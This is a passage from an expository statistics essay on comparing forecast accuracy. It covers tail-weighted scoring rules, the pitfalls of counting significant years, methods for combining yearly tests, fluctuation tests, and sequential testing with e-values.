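| Median number of days per window with a return beyond a forecast quantile | 9 | 4 |
| Significant results | 17.8% | 18.0% |
| Share of them favouring the less cautious model | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Contradicted by the other days, when favouring the less cautious model | 18.4% | 21.1% |
| Contradicted by the other days, when favouring the more cautious model | 6.9% | 10.5% |

The ranking on the other days is also an estimate, and a model's relative accuracy may change over time, so a contradiction doesn't prove that a result was wrong. The gap between 18.4 and 6.9 percent is more informative, since these problems should affect both kinds of result. Its 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points, because the windows for different indices overlap in time and the pairs of models share the same returns. With a bootstrap test, the two rates were closer at the 2.5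 percent level (12.9 against 9.5 percent), but results favouring the less cautious model were still less reliable at the 1 percent level (14.2 against 6.3 percent).

Expected shortfall has a further difficulty, because one sufficiently large loss can reverse any ranking that favours the less cautious forecast, and a tiny chance of such a loss would almost never show up in the record. No test can therefore establish that the less cautious forecast is better without an assumption about how large losses can be. A test can, however, show that it is worse. Over the full period, Coelho's own method, which also allows continuous monitoring, showed for 48 percent of pairs at the 2.5 percent level that the less cautious model was worse on the days when it was less cautious, but it never showed this within a single window.

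### Why not score only the extreme outcomes?

Even if most occasions carry little information, scoring only the floods or crashes rewards forecasts that overstate the risk. In the flood example, the baseline's 5 percent beats the forecaster's 1 percent in every flood year, and a forecast of 100 percent beats both, so the best strategy under this evaluation is to predict a flood every year.

Lerch and colleagues call the problem with evaluating forecasts only on the extreme events that occurred the forecaster's dilemma. Restricting the evaluation to some outcomes multiplies the score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, which makes a proper score improper. If the true density is g, the forecast with the best expected score is proportional to w(y)g(y). With a weight of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, that forecast assigns probability 1 to exceeding the threshold.

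In their simulation, the outcome is normal with variance 2/3 around a mean that varies from case to case. One forecaster knows the mean, another always forecasts the outcome's overall distribution, and a third, the "extremist", knows the mean but adds 2.5 to it. The table shows the forecasters' mean CRPS on all 10,000 cases and on the roughly 5 percent where the outcome exceeds 1.64.

| Forecaster | All cases | Only cases above 1.64 | Weighted CRPS, all cases |
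|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the mean | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases, and the same can happen with serious forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared models of US output growth from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, an autoregression whose coefficients and volatility changed over time beat a simpler one with constant coefficients, with a current-quarter CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330. In the weakest 10 percent of quarters, the simpler model seemed slightly better (0.654 against 0.659). Judging the inflation forecasts on a similarly restricted set of quarters made all four models look better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter, which is hardly plausible.

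An evaluator can safely select occasions using information available when the forecasts were made, for example by keeping all years in which either forecast gave a flood at least a 3 percent chance. Selection causes a problem only when it depends on the outcome.

### Do weighted scores add power?

Some weighted scores emphasise extreme outcomes and remain proper because they still use every occasion. The threshold-weighted CRPS in the last column of the table is

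∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where w(x) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. If the outcome is below the threshold, the forecast still pays for any probability it placed above. The censored likelihood score works similarly. For an outcome in the region of interest it is the ordinary log score, and for any other outcome it is −log of the total probability that the forecast gave to the rest of the range. The conditional likelihood score instead divides the forecast density by the probability of the region and gives zero to all outcomes outside it, so it ignores how likely the region is. It could not distinguish a 1 percent chance of a flood from a 5 percent chance if the two forecasts agreed about how severe a flood would be.

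Lerch and colleagues found that proper weighted scores rarely made the test more powerful. In the output-growth and inflation comparisons, these scores generally gave larger p-values than the ordinary CRPS. In one simulation with 100 heavy-tailed outcomes, they compared a normal forecast with a better one whose tail was partly heavy. As the threshold rose, the tests lost their power to favour the better forecast, and with two of the three weighted scores they increasingly favoured the normal one. When no outcome exceeds the threshold, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecast placed beyond it, so the forecast with the lighter tail scores better. For the same reason, after 20 years without a rare event, a forecast that gave it a 1 percent chance each year scores better than one that gave it 5 percent.

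Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations test weighted scores on the wrong task, because someone who cares only about large losses has no reason to penalise a forecast for describing gains badly. They compared two forecasts of normal outcomes, one with too heavy a left tail and the other with too heavy a right tail. Ordinary scores could not separate them because both were equally far from the truth, but weighted scores focused on the right tail favoured the forecast that was correct there. They also prove that, among tests based on scores that depend only on the forecast within the region of interest, the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful one-sided test. De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023) also find, in *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, that censoring gives more power than conditioning because it keeps more information.

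Holzmann and Klar used Deutsche Bank's daily share returns from 2009 to 2016 to compare two volatility models, one with symmetric tails and one with skewed tails. The difference was not significant under the ordinary log score, with a test statistic of −0.39. Under the censored score, the statistic was 2.38 in favour of the skewed model for losses of more than 1 percent, and −1.93, just short of significance, in favour of the symmetric model for gains. These two differences roughly cancelled in the overall comparison. Losses exceeded 1 percent on about 30 percent of the days, so the test on losses had several hundred relevant observations. With a much higher threshold, it would have had only a few.

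Weighted scores are therefore useful when only part of the range matters and the record contains enough outcomes there. They don't make up for missing events, and they are subject to the limit mentioned in the previous section, that no proper score can reliably separate forecasts by their tail behaviour. If a forecaster mixes the true distribution with a one-in-a-million share of a much heavier-tailed one, the expected score barely changes, but the probabilities of the most extreme outcomes may be wrong by a large factor. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that the limit applies to weighted scores too, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* shows that using several proper scores together does not help.

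## What does the share of years with a significant result show?

An evaluator with a long record can test each year separately and report the yearly rejection rate, which is the share of years in which the test rejected the null hypothesis. A typical summary would be "the forecast significantly beat the no-change rule in 3 of 20 years". To judge whether 3 is many or few, the evaluator needs to know how often the test rejects when the forecast has no advantage, and how often it rejects when the advantage is real. A rejection can occur by chance and a test can miss a real advantage, so the result should not be read as three successes and 17 failures.

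### How many significant years chance produces

Suppose the years are independent and the test rejects with probability p in each. The number of rejections in N years then follows a binomial distribution, so

P(at least k rejections) = sum over j from k to N of C(N, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j years out of N. The table gives these probabilities for 20 years, in percent.

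| Chance of a rejection in one year | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 | At least 4 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 | 8.8 | 1.3 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 5% | 64 | 26 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 88 | 61 | 32 | 13 | 4.3 |

The middle row describes an exact 5 percent test of a forecast with no advantage. Such a forecast has a 64 percent chance of at least one significant year in 20, so a single significant year is not evidence of an advantage. The probability of three or more significant years is 7.5 percent, and the probability of four or more is below 5 percent.

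The top row applies if the yearly tests are two-sided and the evaluator counts only the forecast's significant wins. Half of the false rejections favour the baseline, so the chance of a false win is 2.5 percent in each year, and the probability of three or more in 20 years is 1.3 percent. Three significant years out of 20 are unremarkable if the count includes losses, but fairly strong evidence if the evaluator set out to count wins and found three. A report should state how many rejections went each way.

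The bottom row is for a test whose true size is 10 percent, which is easily possible with 12 monthly observations. Four or more rejections then occur by chance 13 percent of the time. If the test ignores a correlation of 0.5 between successive score differences, its size is 26 percent, and four or more rejections would occur by chance 80 percent of the time.

The number of years with a significant win can even be higher for the wrong forecast. At the rates in Bauer's simulations of 1 percent value-at-risk, the wrong model would have about two significant wins in 20 one-year tests, and the true model would probably have none.

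A surprisingly high count also does not identify the years in which the forecast was really better. If five of 20 years are significant at the 5 percent level, about one would be expected by chance, but the count does not show which one. Climatologists have the same problem when they run one test for each cell of a map. *Detected changes in precipitation extremes at their native scales* (2019) explains that "field significance", which judges all the tests together, gives no information about individual cells.

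*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) simulated comparisons of two equally good algorithms on 100 independent datasets. Counting the significant results overestimated the number of datasets with a real difference, because there were none. When there is a real advantage but the test is weak, the count is too low.

### What a steady improvement looks like

Suppose a forecast is better than its baseline every year, with an effect size of 0.3, and an evaluator runs a two-sided 5 percent t-test on each year's 12 independent monthly score differences. Each test has a power of about 16 percent, so a steady improvement of this size would produce a significant result in about 3 of 20 years on average.

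| Effect size, the same every year | Power of one yearly test | Average number of significant years out of 20 | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.0 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 6% | 1.2 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 2.0 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 16% | 3.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 7.0 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 14 | over 99% |

A rule that requires four rejections detects the forecast whose effect size is 0.3 only about 40 percent of the time. A rule that counts only significant wins and requires three detects it 63 percent of the time. The second rule needs about 26 years of data to reach 80 percent, while a single test on all the months needs a little over seven, according to the sample-size formula.

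Most of the loss of power comes from ignoring the years without a significant result. With an effect size of 0.3, the forecast has a better average score than the baseline in about 85 percent of years. An evaluator who counted those years, significant or not, and required at least 15 out of 20 would detect the advantage 93 percent of the time.

The rejection rate is 10 percent both for a forecast with an effect size of 0.2 under an exact test and for a useless forecast under a test whose true size is 10 percent. The direction of the rejections can help distinguish the two cases. Nearly all of them favour the forecast in the first case, while in the second they should be split about evenly if the score differences are not strongly skewed.

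A steady advantage and an occasional one can also produce similar counts. Suppose a forecast has an effect size of 1.2 in three years, perhaps because of a crisis, and no advantage in the other 17. On average, 3.7 of its yearly tests reject, close to the 3.2 for the steady forecast. An evaluator who suspects a brief advantage can use the test in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024). Its null hypothesis is that the expected score difference is zero throughout the evaluation period, and its alternative is that the difference is nonzero at some point.

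The same arithmetic can show when there are too many significant years. *Risk factors for preterm birth*, a review of medical meta-analyses, uses an excess-significance test, which compares the number of significant studies with the number expected from their power. A forecast with a constant effect size of 0.3 would have seven or more significant years out of 20 only 3 percent of the time. If its supporters reported 12, the likely explanations would include an advantage that varies a great deal, a test that rejects too easily, and selective reporting.

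### Comparing a significant year with a non-significant one

A forecast can be significantly better than no change in 2018 but not in 2019 even if it is equally good in both years, so a manager who concludes that it has stopped working may be wrong. If the effect size is 0.3 every year, there is a 27 percent chance that exactly one of the two tests rejects. After a significant year, there is a 42 percent chance that the next five are all non-significant.

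In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Andrew Gelman compares a p-value of 0.2, which nobody would call significant, with one of 0.005, which many people consider very strong evidence. The corresponding test statistics, 1.28 and 2.81, are only 1.53 standard errors apart. If the two results come from identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of each estimate, so the gap is 1.53/1.41 = 1.08 standard errors of the difference. Two experiments with the same true effect would differ by at least that much 28 percent of the time.

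In an earlier post, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, Gelman reported seeing this mistake in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper. To claim that a forecast got worse, the evaluator has to test the difference between the two yearly means, but that test also has low power. If the effect size fell from 0.3 in one year to zero in the next, a comparison of the two sets of 12 months would detect the change about 11 percent of the time.

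*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) compares the Bank of England's forecasts with a random walk and an autoregression in two sub-periods. In the first, the Bank's advantage was significant under every loss function only for the current quarter and eight quarters ahead. In the second, significance depended heavily on the loss function. These results don't establish that the Bank's advantage changed between the periods, because the pattern of significance can differ even when the underlying accuracy is the same.

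### Vote counting in meta-analysis

Researchers who combine medical or psychological studies call this practice vote counting. Viechtbauer (2016) describes the usual version, in which the reviewer sorts studies into significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant, and takes the most common category as the conclusion. Hedges and Olkin analysed such methods in a 1980 article, *Vote counting methods in research synthesis*. Viechtbauer cites their later result that, when the studies have low power, the rule fails to find a true effect even as the number of studies grows without limit.

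For example, each yearly test of the steady forecast has a 16 percent chance of a significant result, so most years will probably not be significant. The chance that most years are significant is about 3 percent with five years of data and less than 0.01 percent with 20. Adding years therefore makes a majority count more likely to miss a real improvement. For most years to be significant in the long run, each test needs power above 50 percent, which with 12 months per test takes an effect size above 0.62.

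In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of a standard handbook for medical reviews, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call vote counting based on significance "unacceptable". If two studies estimate the same effect but only the larger one is significant, a reviewer using this method counts only the larger one as showing a benefit. McKenzie and Brennan accept counting the direction of every estimate and applying a sign test. They warn that reviewers may count votes without noticing, by writing phrases such as "3 of 10 studies showed improvement".

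Comparing the share of years with a rejection to the 5 percent expected by chance is better than the majority rule. The steady forecast's rejection rate is 16 percent, so this comparison will detect its advantage given enough independent years. But the comparison still counts a year that just missed significance the same as a year in which the forecast did badly, and it doesn't estimate the average gain.

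### Years that are not independent

The binomial probabilities assume independent years. If an analyst re-estimates a model every January from all past data, successive versions share most of their data, so a coefficient that is too high by chance will probably still be too high a year later and may spoil several years of forecasts. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) compares price models with a no-change forecast from 11 yearly starting points, 2014 to 2024. Neighbouring training samples share more than 90 percent of their data, so the paper corrects the variance for correlation between the forecast errors.

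Events can also link the results of different years' tests. A recession that starts in one autumn and ends the following summer affects two yearly tests. Two-year-ahead forecasts made in successive Januaries share a full year of shocks. The yearly tests may also use the same baseline, one that does well in calm periods, so that the forecast looks poor for several years in a row and then very good for several more.

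Dependence between years doesn't change the average number of false rejections, which is one in 20 years for an exact 5 percent test. But it makes them cluster, so many records have none and a few have a lot. If the yearly test statistics are normal and any two have a correlation of 0.2, the chance of four or more false rejections rises from 1.6 to 3.7 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 8 percent, so even four significant years would not meet the usual 5 percent standard.

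This problem also arises in astronomy, where *Testing the Randomness in the Sky-Distribution of Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2008) applied 13 tests to the positions of bursts in the sky. If the tests were independent, there would be a 49 percent chance of at least one being significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone. In one group of short bursts, four tests were significant, and the binomial formula gives that a probability of only 0.3 percent. But the paper warns that the tests were not independent, so this figure would overstate the evidence.

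### Choosing the period after seeing the results

A record can also contain too many significant results because the analyst tried several points at which to end the estimation data and begin the evaluation sample. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often a nominal 5 percent test rejects a true baseline if someone tries every split between 10 and 90 percent of the data and reports the smallest p-value. They considered nested models under squared error, with parameters updated as new data arrive. The test rejected 15 percent of the time when the larger model had one useless extra predictor, and almost 22 percent of the time when it had five.

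Even a search limited to splits between 80 and 90 percent of the data gave a false rejection rate above 10 percent. When the null hypothesis was true, the smallest p-value was most likely to come from a late split, which leaves a short evaluation sample. The power to detect a real improvement was highest with an early split and a long evaluation sample. A significant result that appears only in the last few years of a long record is therefore suspicious if the analyst could have started the evaluation earlier.

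To correct for the full search over start dates with one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3 percent, not 5 percent. Hansen and Timmermann applied this cutoff to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010, with the yield gap between riskier and safer corporate bonds as the predictor. The p-values were often below 5 to 10 percent if the evaluation began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not if it began earlier or later. The smallest was 3.4 percent, which corresponds to an adjusted p-value above 10 percent. With the dividend yield as the predictor, the smallest p-value was below 0.1 percent, and the result remained significant after the correction.

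Analysts may also be tempted to choose the estimation window that gives the most significant result. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated an analyst with 200 observations who tries every rolling window from 30 to 170 observations and reports the most significant result. The false rejection rate was between 17.5 and 25.3 percent, depending on the test, and above 13 percent even when the analyst tried only a few windows. In their calculations, the distortion persisted for very long records.

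An analyst who picks one window in advance avoids this problem but may miss a real advantage. If a predictor becomes useful only halfway through the record, a long window mixes data from before and after the change and may hide it. Inoue and Rossi therefore calculate the statistic for a wide range of windows, take the largest or average value, and use a cutoff that allows for having tried many windows.

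Inoue and Rossi use a different test when the null hypothesis of equal accuracy includes estimation error, because two forecasts may then be equally accurate at only one window length, as in the price example with a trend. They take the smallest absolute statistic and reject only if it exceeds the ordinary cutoff, so a rejection means the forecasts differ significantly at every window length they tried.

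Yearly tests involve similar choices. The evaluator decides whether a year starts in January or April, which year to begin the sample with, and whether to leave out an unusual year. If the evaluator makes these choices after seeing the results, the binomial probabilities no longer apply.

### Rereading published counts

The same reasoning applies to counts over currencies or data series. Inoue and Rossi tested two exchange-rate models against a random walk, using monthly data from 1973 to 2008 and the ten-year window of an earlier study. One model is based on interest-rate differences and the other on a Taylor rule, which links interest rates to inflation and output. At the 5 percent level, the Taylor-rule model beat the random walk for two of ten currencies (those of Canada and the UK), and the interest-rate model beat it for two of eight (those of Canada and Italy).

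If the currencies were independent and the models useless, two or more rejections would occur 8.6 percent of the time for the first model and 5.7 percent for the second, so neither count is convincing alone. Four or more rejections out of the combined 18 would occur 1.1 percent of the time, but that figure is too low because all the exchange rates are against the dollar and Canada appears in both counts. The counts are also consistent with a modest advantage for every currency and tests too weak to detect it. When Inoue and Rossi allowed for a search over windows, they found much more evidence for the models, mainly at short window lengths. They suggest that the models' advantage may change over time, in which case a short window adapts faster.

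The 60 comparisons of the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast, described earlier, are closer to yearly tests because they cover separate decades. The strictest of the three tests rejected in 10 of them, compared with an expected 3 by chance. If the comparisons were independent, 10 or more rejections would occur by chance 0.07 percent of the time. However, the five horizons for one series in one decade use nearly the same outcomes. If all five always rejected together, there would be only 12 independent tests, and the 10 rejections would amount to two. Two or more rejections in 12 tests occur by chance 12 percent of the time. The true probability lies between these figures, so the 10 rejections are weaker evidence for the survey than they would be if the comparisons were independent.

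Rejections in both directions need a different explanation. *Improving forecasting by subsampling seasonal time series* (2021) reports the percentage of Diebold–Mariano tests in which a new method was significantly better or worse than a standard one. For hourly data forecast 33 to 48 hours ahead, the new method was better in 53 percent of cases and worse in 18 percent. An exact test would give 2.5 percent each way if the methods were equally accurate, and fewer than 2.5 percent significant losses if the new method were better for every series. Either the new method is worse for many series, or the test rejects too often, as it tends to do at long horizons. Someone choosing a method for a single series would need to know which explanation is correct.

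*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) tests general-purpose forecasting models against a random walk and finds that most one-sided tests do not reject the null hypothesis. The paper concludes that statistically reliable improvements are rare and that correcting for multiple tests would only make the results more conservative. That is a fair description of the tests, but small, real advantages could also produce a low rejection rate.

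Corrections for multiple tests make a steady advantage even harder to detect. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 yearly tests must be significant at the 0.25 percent level. With an effect size of 0.3, at least one year would reach that level only about 30 percent of the time.

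## How should the results of several years be combined?

An evaluator with several years of monthly score differences can analyze them all together instead of counting the significant years. The methods for doing this test different null hypotheses and can lead to different answers on the same record. In the invented record below, each year has 12 score differences with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the standard error of each yearly mean is 0.058.

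| Year | Mean score difference | One-sided p-value of that year's t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 3.1% |
| 4 | −0.03 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 9.7% |

### One test on all the months

The simplest method puts all 60 months into one series and runs a single Diebold–Mariano test of the null hypothesis that the expected score difference averages zero over the whole record. The 60 differences have a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.205, so the statistic is 0.07/(0.205/√60) = 2.65 and the one-sided p-value is 0.5 percent.

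If a forecast has an effect size of 0.3 in each of 20 years, the statistic is centred on 0.3 × √240 = 4.65. A two-sided 5 percent test then has a power above 99 percent, compared with 40 percent for the rule that requires four significant years.

This calculation can understate the standard error because it treats all months as independent. Suppose the forecast's effect size varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3 and averages zero across years. The 12 months of each year then share the same effect size, and a test at the 5 percent level that treats the 240 months as independent rejects 16 percent of the time. Estimating the long-run variance with enough lags would reduce the problem, but the evaluator would have to choose the number of lags.

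### A t-test on the yearly means

Another approach reduces each year to its mean score difference and applies an ordinary t-test to those means. With N years, yearly means m₁, …, m_N, their average m̄ and their standard deviation s, the statistic is

t = √N × m̄ / s,

and the analyst compares it with Student's t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. Months within a year can depend on each other in any way, because the test uses only the scatter between years. For the five years, s is 0.076 and t is 2.06, just below the one-sided cutoff of 2.13, with a p-value of 5.5 percent. The p-value is much higher than 0.5 percent partly because the yearly means vary more than the monthly scatter predicts (0.076 against 0.058), and partly because five means leave only four degrees of freedom.

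A two-sided t-test on yearly means at the 5 percent level remains valid when some years are more volatile than others, provided the means are independent and normal. Ibragimov and Müller, in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, build on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely showing that the test rejects a true null hypothesis most often when the variances are equal, so unequal variances can only make it reject a true null less often. A one-sided 5 percent test has the same guarantee for up to 14 groups. With 20 years, the formula in the paper raises the one-sided cutoff from 1.729 to 1.730, which makes no practical difference. The theorem also gives a formal justification for the t-tests that financial economists had long run on yearly estimates, following a 1973 paper by Fama and MacBeth.

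The drawback is lower power when there are few years. The table shows the power of two-sided 5 percent tests when the effect size is 0.3 and months are independent.

| Years of monthly forecasts | One t-test on all months | t-test on yearly means |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 43% |
| 10 | 90% | 83% |
| 20 | over 99% | 99% |

Ibragimov and Müller calculate that, in long records, a test on 16 equal groups has at most 5.8 percentage points less power than a test that uses the true variance. The loss is serious only when the data allow only a handful of groups.

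In Shin and Schor's simulations with 1,000 one-step forecasts, the block test's power rose from 19 percent with two blocks to 57 percent with five and 71 percent with ten. With 75 forecasts made 12 steps ahead, all three versions rejected a true null hypothesis between 4.5 and 6.2 percent of the time. But in another design with 1,000 forecasts, the five-block version rejected a true null 9.6 percent of the time.

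The method also requires the years to be independent. If each year's mean has a correlation of 0.2 with the next year's, 0.04 with the one after and so on, a nominal 5 percent test on 20 years rejects a true null hypothesis about 10 percent of the time. Longer blocks reduce this problem, and an evaluator with a long record loses very little power by using them. In the example, grouping the 20 years into ten pairs still gives 98 percent power.

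### Combining the yearly p-values

Sometimes only the yearly p-values are available, for example because each comes from a different published report. Fisher's method adds their logarithms:

F = −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N).

If the forecast and the baseline are equally accurate in every year and the years are independent, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom. Stouffer's method turns each one-sided p-value into the normal value zᵢ that has the same probability above it, and compares

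Z = (z₁ + … + z_N) / √N

with the standard normal distribution. For the five years, F is 23.8 against a 5 percent cutoff of 18.3 and Z is 2.40 against 1.645, so both reject with a p-value of 0.8 percent. For the steady forecast over 20 years, both methods have close to 99 percent power.

The null hypothesis is that the forecast had no advantage in any year, so a rejection shows only that it had one in at least one year. Suppose one of five years has a p-value of 0.1 percent and the other four have p-values of 50 percent. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 3.6 percent and so rejects at the 5 percent level, although four of the years contain no sign of an advantage. Stouffer's method gives 8.3 percent, because those four years have more influence on its result.

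Combining two-sided p-values can mislead because they discard the direction of the result. If a forecast beats the baseline with a p-value of 1 percent in five years and loses to it with a p-value of 1 percent in five others, Fisher's statistic is 92, against a 5 percent cutoff of 31. The forecast's performance differed between years, but it was no better than the baseline overall. Evaluators should therefore combine one-sided p-values that all refer to the same direction.

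Small errors in the yearly tests also accumulate when the tests are combined. Suppose skewed score differences raise each year's statistic by 0.2 on average. A one-sided 5 percent test on a single year then rejects a true null hypothesis 7 percent of the time. Over 20 years, Stouffer's Z shifts by 0.2 × √20 = 0.89, and the combined test rejects 23 percent of the time. A single test on all the months is less affected, because the skewness of a mean shrinks as the sample grows.

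Evaluators sometimes want to know whether any of the results reflect skill. *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020) develops tests for whether any economist in a Bloomberg survey had superior skill for any variable or at any time, controlling for the lucky results that many comparisons produce. Finding such skill would not mean that the same economist is worth following next year.

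### At least k years

A claim that the forecast was better in at least k of N years, such as two of five, needs its own test. The null hypothesis is that the forecast was better in at most k − 1 years. In the worst case, those years have the smallest p-values, so the analyst drops the k − 1 smallest and applies Fisher's method to the rest, with 2(N − k + 1) degrees of freedom.

The test for an advantage in at least two of the five years (k = 2) drops the smallest p-value, 0.9 percent. The other four give a statistic of 14.4, below the 5 percent cutoff of 15.5, and a combined p-value of 7.3 percent. The results therefore support an advantage in at least one year, but not in at least two at the 5 percent level. The test does not identify the years in which the forecast had an advantage.

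The largest k that the test accepts is a lower limit on the number of years in which the forecast has an advantage, and the true number can be much higher. If a forecast has an effect size of 0.3 in all 20 years, the test would typically support an advantage in only about five. Treating that limit as the actual number would repeat the mistake of counting significant results.

### When the size of the improvement varies

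A forecast may help a lot in some years and little in others. Researchers who combine medical studies describe this situation with a random-effects model, in which each year has its own true advantage, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ². A year's observed mean then varies around μ with variance τ² + sᵢ², where sᵢ is that year's standard error. The estimate of μ is a weighted average of the yearly means with weights

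wᵢ = 1 / (τ² + sᵢ²),

and its standard error is 1/√(w₁ + … + w_N). The null hypothesis is μ = 0, which allows the forecast to win in some years and lose in others.

In the invented record, the variance of the yearly means is 0.0058. Monthly noise alone would produce 0.0033, which leaves 0.0025 for τ², so τ is about 0.05. All the years have the same standard error and therefore get the same weight. The estimate of μ is thus 0.07 with a standard error of 0.034, the same as in the t-test on yearly means. Comparing the ratio with normal cutoffs would give a p-value of 2.0 percent, but with only five years it is safer to use the t distribution, which gives 5.5 percent.

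The model can also be used to estimate how often the forecast will be worse than the baseline in later years. If μ is 0.07 and τ is 0.05, the forecast's true advantage is negative in about 8 percent of years, but this figure is only a rough guide because five years are far too few to estimate τ well. Variation between years also lowers power. If the effect size averages 0.3 but varies between years with a standard deviation of 0.3, the t-test on 20 yearly means has a power of 86 percent, compared with 99 percent if the effect were the same every year.

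Weighting years by precision can be a poor choice for score differences, because the years with the largest gains are often the noisiest. Suppose a forecast gains 0.02, 0.03, 0.00 and 0.02 in four calm years, each with a standard error of 0.02, and 0.60 in a crisis year with a standard error of 0.20. The plain average is 0.134. The usual random-effects estimate is 0.022, since the crisis year gets less than 1 percent of the weight. Someone who pays for every unit of error wants the plain average, with its large standard error, because the forecast saved them the most money in the crisis year.

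### An advantage that comes and goes

If an advantage lasts for only part of the record, averaging over everything dilutes it. Giacomini and Rossi proposed the fluctuation test for this case in 2010. It computes a Diebold–Mariano statistic for every run of S consecutive score differences and keeps the largest:

largest value of |sum of the S differences| / √(S × LRV).

The long-run variance, LRV, is estimated from the whole record. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference in loss is zero at every date, not only on average. Some of the many overlapping runs will show large differences by chance, so the cutoff is higher than 1.96. The cutoff is about 3.0 for a two-sided 5 percent test with runs that each cover 30 percent of the record.

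If a forecast has an effect size of 0.5 during six consecutive years out of 20 and no advantage in the others, a single test on all 240 months has 62 percent power, while the fluctuation test with six-year runs has at least 87 percent. The single test is more powerful when the advantage is steady. Plotting the fluctuation test's statistic for every run also shows roughly when the forecast did well, which none of the other methods does.

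The cutoff assumes that the score differences are equally volatile throughout. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Kruse, 2021) shows that this assumption can fail badly. It compares forecasts of US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast over 191 quarters from 1969 to 2017. For forecasts of the current quarter, the standard deviation of the score differences was 28.7 until 1984, 5.0 from 1985 to 2006 and 6.0 afterwards.

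These figures imply an overall standard deviation of about 17. If there is no true advantage and quarters are uncorrelated, a statistic from the early years therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.7 instead of 1, and any given early run exceeds the cutoff about 8 percent of the time. A statistic from 1985–2006 has a standard deviation of only 0.3, so an advantage in those years would have to be about ten times its own standard error to reach the cutoff.

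A wild bootstrap gives the test a cutoff that suits the data. The analyst multiplies each score difference by an independent random number with mean zero and variance one, such as a random sign. This removes any advantage but preserves the pattern of volatility. The analyst repeats this thousands of times, recomputes the statistic each time, and takes the cutoff from the results. The basic version also removes correlation between neighbouring quarters, so it relies on the long-run variance in the statistic to account for that correlation.

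The bootstrap usually strengthened the evidence for the survey. In the ordinary full-record test, with a bandwidth of 30 percent of the record, the current-quarter forecasts beat the no-change baseline at the 1 percent level with bootstrap cutoffs but only at the 10 percent level with standard ones. The fluctuation test showed a clear advantage for the survey until the early 1980s, but this largely disappeared afterward.

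Part of this apparent decline may reflect the scale of the fluctuation statistic, which divides by a variance dominated by the 1970s. This makes the statistic insensitive to later gains, and the bootstrap corrects the cutoff but not the insensitivity. Coroneo and Iacone found that the survey's current-quarter growth forecasts clearly beat a no-change forecast over 1987–2016, when the differences were small but also much less noisy. An evaluator who cares about the recent past should also test it separately, with a starting date chosen for reasons other than the results.

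### Checking the results every year

People often rerun the test each January on all the data so far and stop when it rejects. Even if each test has a size of 5 percent, the chance that at least one of them rejects is higher.

With two checks, each test rejects a true null hypothesis 5 percent of the time. Both reject 1.7 percent of the time because the second test includes the first year's data. The chance of at least one rejection is therefore 5 + 5 − 1.7 = 8.3 percent. The table extends the calculation to more checks, assuming independent, normally distributed score differences with known variance and years of equal length.

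| Number of yearly checks | Chance of at least one false rejection | Cutoff at every check that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.67 |

If the checks continued forever, the test would be certain to reject eventually. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, found in a simulation that common 5 percent tests can reject up to 15 percent of the time when the analyst may stop early. They point out that the same problem arises with old data when an analyst tries a method on part of a dataset and analyses the rest only if the first results are promising.

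The higher cutoffs in the last column, which medical trials have long used, solve the problem if the evaluator fixes the number and timing of the checks in advance. A business that keeps a forecast running for as long as it seems useful has no such plan.

### Betting against the baseline

E-values allow a check at any time. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. Henzi and Ziegel construct one for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. For each occasion,

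E = 1 + λ × d / L,

where d is the baseline's score minus the forecast's score, L is the amount by which the forecast loses to the baseline if the outcome favours the baseline, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses beforehand. If the baseline is at least as good as the forecast, the expected value of d is zero or negative, so the expected value of E is at most 1.

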